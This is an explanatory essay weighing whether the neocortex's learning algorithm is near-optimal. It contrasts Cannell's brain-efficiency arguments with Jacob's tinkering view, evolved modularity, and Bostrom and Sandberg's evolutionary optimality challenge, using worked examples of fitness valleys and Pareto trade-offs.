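# Did evolution find a near-optimal general learning algorithm? The brain's design history and what it suggests for AI

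## The question and the terms it needs

The neocortex, or cortex for short, is the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain. People use it to see, plan movements, speak and do mathematics. Our remote ancestors did no algebra, so at least some of these skills must be learned. The tissue looks broadly similar across the sheet, which has led neuroscientists and AI researchers to ask how good the brain's general method of learning is. Natural selection has acted on nervous systems for more than 500 million years, which may have been long enough to bring the method close to the best possible. But selection only modifies what already exists, and it may have stopped at a design that works well enough but that engineers can beat. The answer matters to AI developers because it affects how far a machine could surpass the brain at learning and whether the brain is a good model to copy.

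A short exchange in the comments on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, covers much of the dispute. One commenter wrote that it is an open question whether anyone will ever greatly improve on the cortex's algorithm for statistical inference. Inference means working out from incomplete data what is probably true or will probably happen, for example that the shape behind the fence is a dog. The commenter thought evolution might have had enough time to solve that problem completely or nearly so. Another commenter found this unlikely, arguing that selection favoured people who reproduced in a complicated environment, where a good immune system and decent muscles also count, and that human brains have on average shrunk over the past 50,000 years. This commenter added that a genetic algorithm, a computer program that breeds candidate solutions and keeps the best, can at least select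 for one narrow task. The first commenter largely agreed about humans but replied that the claim concerned the much older laminar circuit, the pattern of connections across the cortex's layers, which all mammals share in various forms and which has an analogue in birds. The first commenter also replied that selecting for a narrow task could help only so much, because the subject was general intelligence.

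The reply answers the point about the shrinking human brain, since a 50,000-year trend has little bearing on a circuit that mice and people share. But the rest of the objection still applies, because mice also need immune systems and muscles, and the brain competes with other organs for energy in every mammal. The reply also switches from an algorithm to a circuit without explanation, and an argument about one does not automatically apply to the other.

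### The cortex

The human cortex is a folded sheet a few millimetres thick. It makes up over 80 per cent of the brain's volume, according to *Circuits of Neocortex*, a research summary from the Institute of Neuroinformatics in Zurich. It holds about 20 billion of the brain's roughly 80 billion neurons, according to *Brain Efficiency*, an essay by Jacob Cannell, who argues on LessWrong that the brain is close to optimal in several respects. A neuron receives signals through branching fibres and, when they are strong enough, sends a brief electrical pulse to other neurons along an output fibre, the axon. Neurons connect at junctions called synapses, which vary in how strongly they pass on signals and change in strength with experience. Most neuroscientists think these changes are the main physical basis of learning. Cannell describes the synapse as combining computation, memory and learning,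 whereas an ordinary computer keeps its processor and memory apart.

Anatomists usually count six layers in the cortex. Douglas and Martin (2004) concede that this count is an idealisation, but add that it is perhaps the only framework for models of cortical circuits on which everyone agrees. In the textbook scheme, layer 4 receives much of the sensory input, layers 2 and 3 send signals mainly to other parts of the cortex, and layer 5 sends signals down towards the brainstem and spinal cord. The cortex also divides across its surface into areas with different functions, such as vision at the back of the head and movement control nearer the front.

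The areas resemble one another more than their different jobs would suggest. Harris and Shepherd (2015) report in *The neocortical circuit* that cortical neurons fall into a few major classes, whose properties are remarkably similar from area to area. Granier, Wilmes and colleagues (2025), in *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation*, likewise describe the same components and connection patterns repeating across areas and mammalian species. The Institute of Neuroinformatics calls it a paradox that the local circuits of the human cortex look so much like a mouse's. Some anatomical evidence also supports the remark about birds. Wang, Brzozowska-Prechtl and Karten reported in 2010 that a hearing region of the chicken brain has layers of cells joined by narrow columns. Memory Key's summary of their paper, *Our brains not as unique as we thought*, dates the shared circuitry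 to at least 300 million years ago. Whether birds and mammals inherited this pattern or evolved it separately is still disputed.

The similarity has limits. Layer 4 is thick in the main visual area and hard to make out in the motor areas. *A Laminar Organization for Selective Cortico-Cortical Communication*, a review from Washington University in St. Louis, starts from the premise that the hundreds of pathways between cortical areas could not serve such different functions if their cells and synapses were all alike.

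### Hardware, learning algorithm, learned circuit

"The brain is optimal" can mean at least three things, which a toy example helps to separate. Suppose a synapse has strength *w*, which grows by η × *x* × *y* after each moment of activity. Here *x* is the activity of the sending neuron, *y* is the activity of the receiving neuron, and η is a small constant that sets how fast the strength changes. If *w* is 0.5, η is 0.1 and both neurons are active at level 1, the new strength is 0.6. Neurons that are active together become more strongly connected, an idea that goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb. The cortex does something more elaborate, but this example is enough to define the terms.

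The rule for changing *w* is a learning algorithm, a procedure that alters a system's connections in response to experience. Applied to billions of synapses over several years, it produces learned circuits, the skills and representations that let someone recognise a cousin or read Greek. The cells, fibres and chemistry that carry out the rule are the hardware. Any of the three can be good while another is bad. A fast chip can run a poor learning algorithm, and an excellent learning algorithm will produce a poor visual circuit in an animal raised in the dark.

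*Brain Efficiency* makes a similar but finer division. Its measures of energy, space and speed describe hardware. Learning efficiency, usually called data efficiency, is the amount of observation a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, and it is a property of the learning algorithm. Cannell also lists software efficiency, meaning how well the learned algorithms suit important tasks, but says the essay does not directly address it. The essay's figures for power and volume, even if all correct, therefore don't show how well people reason.

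The distinction also shows why people can know so much that evolution could not have prepared them for. Another online essay, *My computational framework for the brain*, gives the example of the parts of a rocket engine, which the cortex can learn as concepts, along with the relations between them, even though evolution did not build them in. If selection perfected anything here, it was the procedure for learning such concepts.

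The laminar circuit fits this scheme awkwardly. Genes and early development lay down its general plan, so it is not a learned circuit, though experience adjusts its synapses throughout life. Nor is it a learning algorithm, because the same wiring could in principle support several rules for changing synaptic strength. Harris and Shepherd write only that similar circuits "suggest" a common strategy for processing different kinds of information. An old and widespread circuit is evidence for an old and widespread learning algorithm, but the algorithm still has to be inferred, and the first commenter's argument depends on that inference.

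### Local and global optima

In a hypothetical animal, two genes each have an old and a new version. Fitness is the animal's expected number of surviving offspring, measured on a fixed scale. An animal with both old versions has a fitness of 1.0. Changing either gene alone lowers fitness to 0.9, perhaps because the new parts do not work with the old ones. Changing both raises it to 1.2.

The double change is better, but selection acting one step at a time will not reach it. A mutant with only one change leaves nine descendants for every ten that its unchanged rivals leave. After twenty generations, its numbers relative to theirs have fallen to about an eighth of their starting level (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12), so the lineage usually dies out before the second mutation occurs. The starting pair is a local optimum, a design that no small change improves. The pair with both changes is the global optimum,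 the best design possible under the stated constraints. Biologists call the dip between them a fitness valley. Populations sometimes cross one, for example when the second mutation occurs before the first has disappeared.

Both terms are relative. If a single mutation could alter both genes at once, the starting pair would no longer be a local optimum, because the better design would be one step away. Adding a third gene to the example would raise the number of combinations from four to eight, and one of the new ones might be better than the old global optimum. So it makes no sense to call a brain globally optimal without saying which other brains or machines it is being compared with.

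### What a claim of optimality has to state

The design must also be best at something. In *Is optimization a good metaphor of evolution?*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette calls this the problem of specification and raises it as a general difficulty with optimality arguments about the brain. He adds that evolution depends on its own history in a way that a global optimisation procedure does not. A usable claim therefore needs a goal, a set of alternatives and the constraints that all of them must meet.

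A LessWrong discussion titled *Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?* shows how much a judgement of optimality can depend on what is measured. It began with Cannell's statement that evolution reliably finds Pareto-optimal designs (a term explained below). One participant offered plants as a counterexample. A solar cell of 39 per cent efficiency, connected to an electrolysis unit of about 95 per cent, turns some 37 per cent of sunlight into chemical energy, roughly ten times what plants achieve. Cannell answered that the comparison depends on which output one counts. By the figures Cannell cited, photosynthesis can convert up to 28 per cent of the light into the molecules that fuel the plant cell's own chemistry, about 9 per cent into sugar, and 3 to 6 per cent into harvestable crops. The engineered system's lead is then about 1.3-fold, fourfold, and six- to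 twelvefold, respectively.

Cannell then restricted the claim to biological goals, excluding human uses. That makes it easier to defend but less useful to an engineer, who does not need a machine that grows from a seed or copies its own DNA. Learning is a more favourable case for Cannell than photosynthesis, and I think the most favourable in biology, because animals and engineers want something similar from it: good predictions from limited experience. They still work under very different constraints, since a cortex has to assemble itself from living cells and run on the energy in food.

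### Trade-offs and the Pareto frontier

Most designs have several conflicting goals. *Neural Optimization* (Pallasdies, Norton and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the branching shape of a single neuron. Running a separate fibre from the cell body to every synapse gives the shortest delays but uses the most material. Letting synapses share branches saves material but slows the signals. One shape dominates another if it is at least as good on both delay and material and better on at least one. A shape is Pareto optimal if no other shape dominates it, which means that any shape better on one measure is worse on the other. Together, the Pareto optimal shapes make up the Pareto frontier.

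Speed and energy trade off in the same way for a whole brain. Cannell estimates that a brain-equivalent machine would need around 10 watts to run at the brain's top rate of about a thousand steps a second. At a million steps a second it would need about 10 kilowatts, and at a billion about 10 megawatts. If those figures are right, none of the three machines beats another on both speed and energy. A machine that needed 100 watts to run at the brain's pace would be off the frontier, because the 10-watt version is just as fast and uses less energy. The figures are contested, and *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* is a full-length rebuttal of Cannell's energy analysis.

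A design can look wasteful on one measure and still lie on the frontier. Chandrasekhar and Navlakha, whose work Pallasdies and colleagues review, found that neurons from several brain regions and species lie close to the frontier for delay and wire length. Yet for both macaques and the worm *C. elegans*, researchers have found layouts that use less wire than the real ones. Learning also involves a trade-off, between adapting quickly to new experience and preserving what the animal already knows.

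Being on the frontier is a much weaker distinction than being the global optimum, because a frontier can hold many designs. It also becomes easier to achieve as more measures are added, since a design needs only some combination of strengths that no rival matches. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, a post about a contest on the essay, describes Cannell's claim in terms of a frontier of speed, energy efficiency and memory bandwidth, which are all measures of hardware. In a LessWrong comment, Cannell goes further and says the brain is reasonably close to Pareto efficiency in "intelligence per watt" for irreversible computers, the ordinary kind that erase information as they work and so must give off heat. That version names a measure and a set of alternatives, but intelligence per watt may matter very little to an engineer with plenty of power available.

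### Where the two sides part

Part of the disagreement is about how much of the mind comes from general learning. On the universal learning view, a general mechanism learns most mental skills, with little built in beyond that mechanism, its rewards and a rough layout. On the evolved modularity view, the mind consists largely of innate mechanisms, each specialised for a problem that our ancestors faced. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an earlier essay by Cannell, compares the two views and defends the first. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, also defends it in an answer to CuriousApe11 (2023), in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, where he writes that evolution is mostly designing an algorithm that learns within a lifetime. Byrnes names Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby as giving such learning a smaller role. If they are right, there may be no single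 learning algorithm that selection could have made near-optimal. Even if Byrnes is right that there is one, it could be mediocre.

People who accept that a general learning algorithm exists can still disagree over whether there is a best one. Every learner needs an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that make it prefer some explanations of its data over others, and a bias that suits one environment may mislead in another. They also disagree about how well natural selection searches. Optimists cite the age of the laminar circuit and the number of animals that have carried it, while sceptics cite fitness valleys and the older brain structures from which the cortex had to develop.

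If neurons operate near physical limits, that suggests selection is powerful, but it may not show that selection could find a near-optimal learning algorithm. A cell can become more energy-efficient through many small improvements, and nobody has shown that learning algorithms improve in the same gradual way.

The most direct test is to compare the cortex with machines that learn. An artificial system that reached the same skills from less experience, under the same limits on energy and size, would refute the claim that the cortex is close to the best possible. The two sides disagree on what would make such a comparison fair, and on how much of an animal's inherited wiring should count as its ancestors' experience.

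## The case that the cortex is close to the best possible

Jacob Cannell makes the fullest argument that the cortex learns about as well as anything could. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) argues that the brain is mostly one general learner, and *Brain Efficiency* (2022) argues that this learner is about as good as its energy, size and experience allow. The second claim depends on the first, because Cannell has detailed evidence about only a few of the brain's jobs, mainly vision, and extends it to the rest on the grounds that the whole cortex works the same way.

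### The universal learning view

Cannell defines a universal learning machine as one that starts with a prior (another name for an inductive bias), a utility function that scores outcomes, and the machinery for learning. It continually revises an internal program that turns a stream of observations into a stream of actions. In principle, it weighs every possible program by its fit to the data and its usefulness. No physical machine can do that, so a brain would have to approximate it.

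Cannell allows for a small library of simple innate circuits, in addition to the learning machinery, its rewards and a rough layout. Learning might then build on these circuits, as in the case of taste. Infants have basic taste detectors and simple likes and dislikes, which feedback from digestion and general health refines over the years, until some adults enjoy coffee and beer. Cannell says that 99.999 per cent of the adult mind, measured as algorithmic information, comes from culture, but gives no calculation for the figure.

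The evolved modularity view differs from Cannell's mainly over where complex circuits come from. It holds that selection found the circuit for recognising faces over millions of years, rather than each brain finding it in childhood. If learning within a lifetime can make only small local adjustments, the complex parts must be innate. Cannell thinks such learning can do much more and describes it as global optimisation, citing ferrets whose hearing cortex came to process vision and blind people who navigate by echoes. The phrase refers to a brain's search for good learned circuits, not selection's search for a good learning algorithm. A learning algorithm that escapes local optima could still be a local optimum of selection's search.

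An early commenter on the essay suspected that general learning, if the brain has it, is an inefficient fallback for when specialised modules fail. The commenter pointed out that specialised regions sit in much the same places in different people and even different species, that damage to one of them can cause a lasting and specific disability such as face blindness, and that some newborn mammals already behave in complex ways. Cannell replied that damage to a brain region also destroys whatever it has learned, so face blindness fits both views. Cannell also argued that innate behaviour comes mostly from the brainstem and other old structures, and that small, short-lived animals depend on it more because they have less time to learn. Rabbits, for example, use their cortex for movement much less than large primates do.

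If true, the fallback theory would damage the case for optimality even if the cortex could learn anything, because selection acts only weakly on a mechanism that animals seldom need.

More recent views related to the universal learning view give evolution a larger role. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, proposes that the brain has many specific, evolved cost functions, signals that train different parts of the cortex to learn what the animal needs. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes describes a brain that combines large-scale learning in the cortex with evolved reflexes in the hypothalamus and brainstem. If these views are right, an excellent learning algorithm could still serve an animal badly when its training signals were poor.

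### What Cannell measures and leaves out

The brain does not do equally well on all of Cannell's measures.

| Measure | What it counts | Cannell's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Operations per joule | Within about a factor of ten of physical limits, given the brain's size |
| Space | Operations per unit of area or volume | Perhaps 10 to 100 times larger than the physical minimum, partly because a smaller brain would overheat |
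| Speed | Delay in performing learned tasks | About a million times slower than digital computers, but a good use of a small energy budget |
| Circuits | Size and number of steps for basic tasks | Probably efficient, though hard to judge |
| Data | Observations needed to reach a given skill | No sign of inefficiency against machines of similar size and power |

Cannell concludes that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine can be with 10 watts of power, a radius of 10 centimetres and a lifetime of about 10 billion steps of experience. This is a claim about a global optimum, but only under constraints that exclude most of the machines an engineer would want to build.

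Two footnotes narrow Cannell's claim further. In one, Cannell limits it to tasks that mattered to animals, such as vision, and concedes that the case for inefficiency is "quite strong" for recent tasks such as multiplying large numbers. The other excludes learned software, such as the methods people use to discover physical theories or choose investments, which Cannell says culture is still changing quickly.

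### An old design that all mammals share

Parts of the brain's design are old and shared by many species, so a variant that learned slightly faster with no drawbacks would have had many chances to appear and spread. The neuroscientist Jennifer Dugas-Ford describes the neocortex as "virtually identical" across mammals in UChicago Medicine's *Homolog of Mammalian Neocortex Found in Bird Brain*. Cannell adds that all vertebrates have basal ganglia, deep structures that help select actions and, in Cannell's account, also route information between cortical areas.

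Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects it to destroy humanity and Cannell's main opponent, also uses a biological system's age as a guide to how well evolution has optimised it. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell's 2023 restatement of the argument, quotes him granting that ATP synthase, an enzyme that produces the cell's main energy carrier, may be close to 100 per cent efficient, and noting that it is over 1.5 billion years old. Yudkowsky thinks the biological software for general intelligence, which is much younger, is nowhere near that standard. Cannell replies in effect that this software is older than Yudkowsky supposes, because a human brain is a scaled-up primate brain.

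If the learning algorithm is as old as the circuit, it is probably at or near a local optimum, because evolution has probably tried most of the small changes that would help. Its age is much weaker evidence that it is near the global optimum. Suppose a particular mutation has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in any birth. Two such mutations will then arise together about once in a trillion births, and five about once in 10^30. If a better algorithm needed five changes at once, and fewer gave no benefit, evolution would be very unlikely to find it, even over the whole history of mammals.

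### A short genetic description

The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. Cannell counts about 100 trillion synapses. Identifying each synapse's target among some 80 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, or 3.6 × 10^15 bits for all the synapses. The human genome has about 3 billion letters and can hold at most 6 billion bits, which is 600,000 times too few. Cannell thinks genes can specify every connection in a brain of up to about a thousand neurons. In larger brains, genes have to encode modules and the rules for growing them. The main visual area has about 200 million neurons in humans, yet it may need no more genetic code than a much smaller module.

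This is good evidence that experience supplies much of the detail, although compact rules can also generate a good deal of innate structure. Cannell also argues that simple solutions are exponentially easier to find. A random search through bit strings would find a particular 20-bit program about once in a million tries and a particular 40-bit program about once in a trillion. Natural selection builds on partial successes rather than searching at random, but shorter programs should still have an advantage.

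If the best learning algorithm is short, selection could plausibly have found it. But many short programs learn badly. If a mediocre learner takes 20 bits and the best takes 40, then by the same reasoning the mediocre one would turn up about a million times sooner. Shortness therefore better explains why brains would have a general learner than why they would have the best one. Cannell also acknowledges that selection favors building in skills that are useful in every generation, and that the balance between these and general learning is hard to quantify.

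### Recognition in a few steps

Primates can recognise objects and do some other mental tasks in 100 milliseconds to a second. Cannell allows about 10 milliseconds for each step, in which neurons gather a few pulses and pass on a signal, so there is time for only a dozen to a hundred steps. A processor running at a billion cycles a second completes 100 million cycles in a tenth of a second. Cannell infers that the cortex learns circuits of near-optimal depth, where depth is the number of sequential steps.

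Computing something in fewer steps takes more parallel hardware. Adding 1,024 numbers one at a time takes 1,023 steps with one adder. Adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, takes only ten steps but needs 512 adders at the start. A shallow circuit can still use more hardware than it needs, and it is on the Pareto frontier for depth and size only if no circuit of the same depth is smaller. Cannell calls the question of circuit size "more complex".

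The step count also does not show that fewer steps would fail, which would require proving a lower bound for the task. Neurons are so slow that a thousand-step circuit would take ten seconds to detect a leopard, so any animal that must react quickly needs shallow circuits. A mediocre learning algorithm that worked within the same time limit would have to produce shallow circuits too. Fast recognition is therefore evidence about the learned circuits, and it supports at most the claim that their delay is near-optimal. Judging the learning algorithm would also require knowing how much experience it needed to find those circuits and what other algorithms could have found from the same experience.

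Cannell has stronger evidence from circuits for which theory independently suggests the best design. The retina compresses an image by comparing the light at each point with the light around it, which removes much of the redundancy in natural scenes. In the first visual area of the cortex, neurons respond to simple local patterns such as edges. The theory of sparse coding, in which a few active neurons out of many represent each image, explains why these patterns encode images efficiently.

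Cannell also argues that much of the brain's work amounts to multiplying a list of input signals by a grid of connection strengths. For M inputs and N outputs, the most efficient flat analog layout is a crossbar, in which M wires cross N wires with an adjustable device at each of the M × N crossings. Cannell sees a three-dimensional version of the crossbar in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain important for movement.

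These examples could reflect global optima for narrow tasks. But development rather than learning sets the basic layout of the retina and the cerebellum, and early vision is only one of the things the cortex learns. Cannell extends the result to the whole cortex, arguing that visual areas are generic tissue that happens to receive visual input. Even if that is right, an algorithm that works very well for images, where neighbouring points are closely related, may work less well for grammar or arithmetic.

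### Large brains in three lineages

Very large brains evolved separately in primates, whales and elephants. Cannell puts the number of cortical neurons at about 6 billion in elephants (out of some 250 billion in the whole brain), 37 billion in long-finned pilot whales and 20 billion in humans. All three groups include species that live 40 years or more. Cannell links brain size to lifespan through memory. A person who lives through 10 billion moments of experience, at about 100,000 bits each after compression, takes in some 10^15 bits, which is also Cannell's upper estimate of what the synapses can store. The match depends on the assumed compression, and if that assumption were wrong by a factor of ten, the two figures would differ by the same factor.

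If growth stopped at similar sizes because more neurons no longer brought a net benefit, each lineage may have reached a local optimum in scale, and the similarity between them would weakly suggest a more general optimum. But this is little evidence about the learning algorithm, because all three lineages inherited the basic design of their cortex from an early mammal, even though they evolved large size separately.

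Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) suggests that birds could be a more independent case, but the origin of the circuit they share with mammals is disputed. Medical Xpress' *Study finds mammalian and avian brains share corticosensory microcircuit* (2015) suggests that if the two groups converged on the circuit, the reason may be that it is the simplest architecture. Being the simplest would not necessarily make it the best. If both groups instead inherited the circuit, it is older but was not discovered repeatedly, so an advocate of optimality cannot cite both the greater age and the repeated discovery.

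A near-optimal learning algorithm would still leave room for greater intelligence. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell attributes human language to roughly ten times the training computation of other primates, the result of a brain three times larger, a youth three times longer and some design changes. People and monkeys could have equally good learning algorithms and still differ enormously in what they can do.

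### The resemblance to deep learning

Artificial neural networks trained on natural images, with each unit connected to a small patch of the picture, typically learn features in their first layers like those in the brain's first visual area. Cannell cites other networks that develop two separate processing streams, as the visual cortex does, or units specialised for categories of object. In the 2023 essay, Cannell explains these similarities by arguing that intelligence has a single "algorithmic signature", approximate Bayesian inference, which means revising the probabilities of competing explanations as evidence comes in. According to Cannell, evolution found it several times and AI researchers worked out much of it in the 1990s.

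If evolution and engineers had independently arrived at the same design, that would be better evidence for a global optimum than the cortex's age is, because engineers can make jumps that natural selection cannot. But Cannell also describes deep learning as reverse engineering of the brain. The more accurate that description is, the less the resemblance counts as evidence, because a copy resembles the original whether or not the original is good.

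The resemblance is also mainly between learned circuits. Cannell reports in the 2015 essay that a wide variety of learning algorithms can reproduce cortical features when trained on suitable sensory data. This supports the universal learning view because it shows that such features need not be innate. But it weakens the case for optimality, because if many algorithms produce the same features, we cannot tell from the features which algorithm the cortex uses or how good it is. Cannell doubts that the brain uses backpropagation, the standard way to compute how each connection in an artificial network should change to reduce error.

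*Brain Efficiency* contains one argument about learning algorithms themselves. An ideal learner with room for M candidate models can discard about half of them with each bit of evidence, so ten bits reduce 1,024 candidates to one. It refills the freed memory with new candidates, and after T steps it has tested at most about M × T models. Total computation therefore limits what any learner can achieve. Cannell also assumes that successful models are spread evenly among the possible ones, and derives a power law. In a simple form, error is *a* × C^(−*b*), where C is training computation and *a* and *b* are constants. Deep learning systems follow such laws, and Cannell concludes that the brain does too and that both belong to the optimal broad class.

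Learners in the same class can differ greatly in how much computation they need. If two of them have *b* = 0.1 but one has twice the *a* of the other, the one with the larger *a* needs 2^10, or about a thousand, times as much computation to reach the same error. Cannell also infers the brain's power law from that of artificial networks rather than measuring it.

### Conserved and optimal

A trait can persist for a long time without being the best design, as mammalian necks show. Mammals almost always have seven neck vertebrae, however long the neck is. Swans have 22 to 25, so their necks are more flexible than those of giraffes, which have seven very long ones. *Breaking evolutionary and pleiotropic constraints in mammals* attributes the constant number to the harm that comes with changing it, including childhood cancers. About 7.5 per cent of human conceptions have an unusual number, but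 virtually all of them die before reproductive age. Selection can therefore keep the number at seven even if a different number would make a better neck.

Biologists call such links between traits pleiotropic. *Internalized Evolutionary Inertia on Body Plan Evolution* says they arise because developmental processes depend on the same genes, signals or mechanical interactions, so a disturbance in one spreads to others. The number of neck vertebrae is fixed early in development. According to *Evo-Devo of the Human Vertebral Column*, so many processes interact at that stage that even slight disturbances do damage elsewhere. *A cellular basis for the hourglass pattern in vertebrate embryogenesis* reports that in mice and zebrafish, cells in the highly conserved middle stages of development use a larger share of genes with widespread roles. *The Predictable Network Topology of Evolutionary Genomic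 Constraint* (Wollenberg Valero, 2024) likewise found that evolutionary constraint in placental mammals increases towards the centre of gene networks.

The genetic code is an even better test, because researchers can calculate how good it is. The code assigns three-letter stretches of DNA or RNA, called codons, to the amino acids that make up proteins. *Frozen Accident Pushing 50* (2017) describes it as arguably the central piece of information that all life shares, so it is far older than any brain. One measure of a code's quality is how little damage results when a cell misreads a letter. Novozhilov, Wolf and Koonin (2007), in *Evolution of the genetic code*, report that the standard code is more robust by this measure than a substantial majority of random codes, but they call it only a "partial optimization" in the title. *Inclusion of the fitness sharing technique in an evolutionary algorithm*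 describes a computer search that easily found better codes, and it places the real one "far from the best possible codes".

That search also found no deep valleys around the real code. Francis Crick's idea of a "frozen accident" offers another reason the code has barely changed. Once thousands of proteins depend on a codon's meaning, changing it alters them all at once.

The cortex's learning algorithm could be frozen in a similar way. A mutation that changed how synapses gain and lose strength might affect every cortical area at once, along with the rewards and reflexes that evolved around the old rule, so an animal could learn better and still die of seizures. Cannell's side can reasonably reply that a new learning rule might do less damage than a new genetic code, because tissue that learns can adjust to changes elsewhere and a table of codons cannot. The cortex also varies greatly in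 size from mouse to whale, so it is not frozen in every respect, but adding more of the same tissue does not require a new rule.

Biologists recognised the constraint on necks by finding the abnormal embryos and seeing that the harm was elsewhere in the body. The equivalent for the cortex would be a survey of mutations that alter its learning rule. If nearly all of them made animals learn worse, the rule would be close to a local optimum for learning. If some made animals learn better but harmed them in other ways, those side effects would help explain why the rule has lasted so long.

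## The case that evolution stopped at a workable design

The case against optimality starts from how natural selection builds things. In *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977), François Jacob, a geneticist at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, thought selection worked more like a tinkerer, who has no plan and makes something workable out of string, bits of wood and old cardboard. He rejected the common comparison with an engineer, who plans the product in advance, uses purpose-made materials and tools, and, if good at the job, comes close to the best that the technology of the time allows.

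One of Jacob's examples is the lung. Some freshwater fish living in stagnant pools swallowed air and absorbed oxygen through the wall of the oesophagus. Fish with a larger surface there did better, so the oesophagus developed pouches that eventually became lungs. Each step improved on the one before, but an engineer designing a lung from scratch would be unlikely to start with an oesophagus. Jacob also held that physical constraints matter most in simple systems and that history matters more as complexity grows. If so, an enzyme such as ATP synthase could be close to perfect even if the brain is not.

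Jacob's final example is the human brain. He described a neocortex added on top of older structures that handle emotion and bodily needs, with poor coordination between the two, and compared the result to a jet engine on an old horse cart. This anatomy is out of date. Cisek and Hayden (2022), in *Neuroscience needs evolution*, describe evidence that lampreys, whose ancestors split from ours about half a billion years ago, have forebrain circuits that may correspond to the neocortex. Mammals therefore probably modified an old structure rather than adding a new one. That is still tinkering, and it leaves less freedom of design than adding a new part would.

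Engineers call a clumsy but workable solution a kluge. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in *Kluge* (2008) that the human mind is one, with memory as a leading example. A computer can fetch an item by its address, whereas people rely on cues and context, so remembering where they parked yesterday can make it harder to remember where they parked today. But such faults are weak evidence about the learning algorithm, because a learner picks up whatever habits its past rewards favoured, whether or not they are rational. In the interview *Xaq Pitkow shares his principles for studying cognition in our imperfect brains* (Middlebrooks, 2025), the theoretical neuroscientist adds that an animal that looks incompetent in a laboratory task may be doing nearly the best it can given its mistaken assumptions about the task.

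### The evolved modularity view

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, who helped found evolutionary psychology, apply similar reasoning to the mind as a whole. They argue that selection keeps whatever solves a problem that affects reproduction, even if untidily, and doesn't tend towards simple, general principles. Because they think different problems usually need different solutions, they expect the mind to have specialised parts, just as the body has a heart and a liver rather than one general-purpose organ.

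They also argue that a purely general learner could not have learned all the behavior an animal needs. An animal with ten possible actions at each of six steps has a million possible sequences, most of them useless or fatal. Some lessons also take longer than a lifetime to learn. Mating with a sibling tends to produce less healthy offspring, but no individual has enough children or enough time to discover this by trial and error, so an aversion to it has to come from selection.

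If Cosmides and Tooby are right, there was little selection pressure to perfect a general learning algorithm. But their arguments are strongest against a learner with no innate guidance, which few people defend. An aversion to siblings could be an innate signal that trains an otherwise general cortex. The million sequences are a problem for a learner without an inductive bias, but a fairly general bias, such as a preference for actions that worked in similar situations, would narrow the search greatly.

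Memory shows how a brain could be a patchwork and still learn in a general way. Cisek and Hayden cite a proposal by Murray and colleagues that people have seven memory systems, which evolved at different times. Reinforcement memory came first, navigation memory followed, and a form of social memory appeared in the human lineage within the past 5 million years. An engineer would probably not have divided memory up like this. Yet all seven systems could use the same rule for changing synapses, and we can't tell whether they do just from the fact that the brain has specialised areas.

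### Why evolution did not already do it

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) offer a test for where an engineer should expect to beat an evolved design. Writing about drugs and genetic changes meant to enhance people, they ask of each proposal why we have not already evolved to be that way. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. If nobody can answer it, the supposed improvement probably has a hidden drawback. They accept three kinds of answer: that trade-offs have changed since our ancestors' time, that we want something other than reproductive fitness, and that evolution could not reach the better design.

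A new learning algorithm in a machine cannot be toxic to the body, so the warning about hidden harms matters less there. But anyone who expects to improve on the cortex should still be able to explain why half a billion years of selection did not produce that improvement.

The human brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, or about 60 per cent in newborns. Bostrom and Sandberg infer that a brain that used more energy could have burdened hunter-gatherers but could benefit people with plenty of food. Similarly, a learning algorithm that needed more energy, more wiring or a longer childhood could have failed in animals but could still work well in a data centre.

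Other trade-offs lie within the algorithm. Suppose an animal estimates how much food a patch holds, and after each visit moves its estimate a fraction η of the way towards what it found. Once the estimate has settled, chance variation between visits gives it an error variance of η/(2 − η) times that of a single visit. With η at 0.1, this is about 5 per cent, and if the patch suddenly changes, the estimate covers half the difference in seven visits. With η at 0.01, the error variance is only 0.5 per cent, but covering half the difference takes 69 visits. An engineer whose data are stable can choose the slower setting and get better estimates by moving along the Pareto frontier, without needing a better algorithm than the animal's.

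An engineer might improve on the brain because selection favoured brains that left descendants, whereas the engineer may want something else, such as accurate predictions about proteins. Bostrom and Sandberg give the analogy of a mediocre technician who could never design a car but could turn a BMW into a crude rain collector. This argument applies better to the brain's rewards than to its learning algorithm. If capture is a hundred times as harmful to an animal as a needless escape, the animal should run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 per cent, and it will usually be running from nothing. It runs so readily because capture is so much worse, not because its inference is bad, and it still gains from estimating the chance accurately. Bostrom and Sandberg themselves say the argument is no help where selection's standard and ours coincide, and for inference they largely do.

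Evolution cannot reach some designs because living tissue cannot make them, such as a titanium skeleton or, probably, a fast silicon chip. Learning may be limited in the same way. Pitkow told Middlebrooks that learning in the brain is largely local, meaning that the change at a synapse depends mainly on signals available there. AI systems don't have this restriction. They can use backpropagation, which passes the error at the network's output back through every layer, and tissue may have no good way to do that.

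However, Bostrom and Sandberg require that evolution be unable to achieve the result, not only unable to use the engineer's method. If the brain achieves nearly the same effect with local signals, backpropagation gives engineers no advantage in this respect. Pitkow thinks the brain may approximate gradient descent, which repeatedly changes connections in the direction that reduces error, but says we do not know what the approximations are.

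Tissue could support other designs that evolution has trouble reaching because the intermediate steps would lower fitness. The human appendix may be an example. Before surgery existed, losing it would probably have raised fitness, because appendicitis kills. But a smaller appendix becomes infected more easily, so selection may have been unable to shrink it away gradually, whereas a surgeon can remove it in one step. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, an updated version of the test, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) stress that engineers can work backwards from a goal and make all the necessary changes together. For a learning algorithm, these could include changes to the learning rule, the rewards and the hardware.

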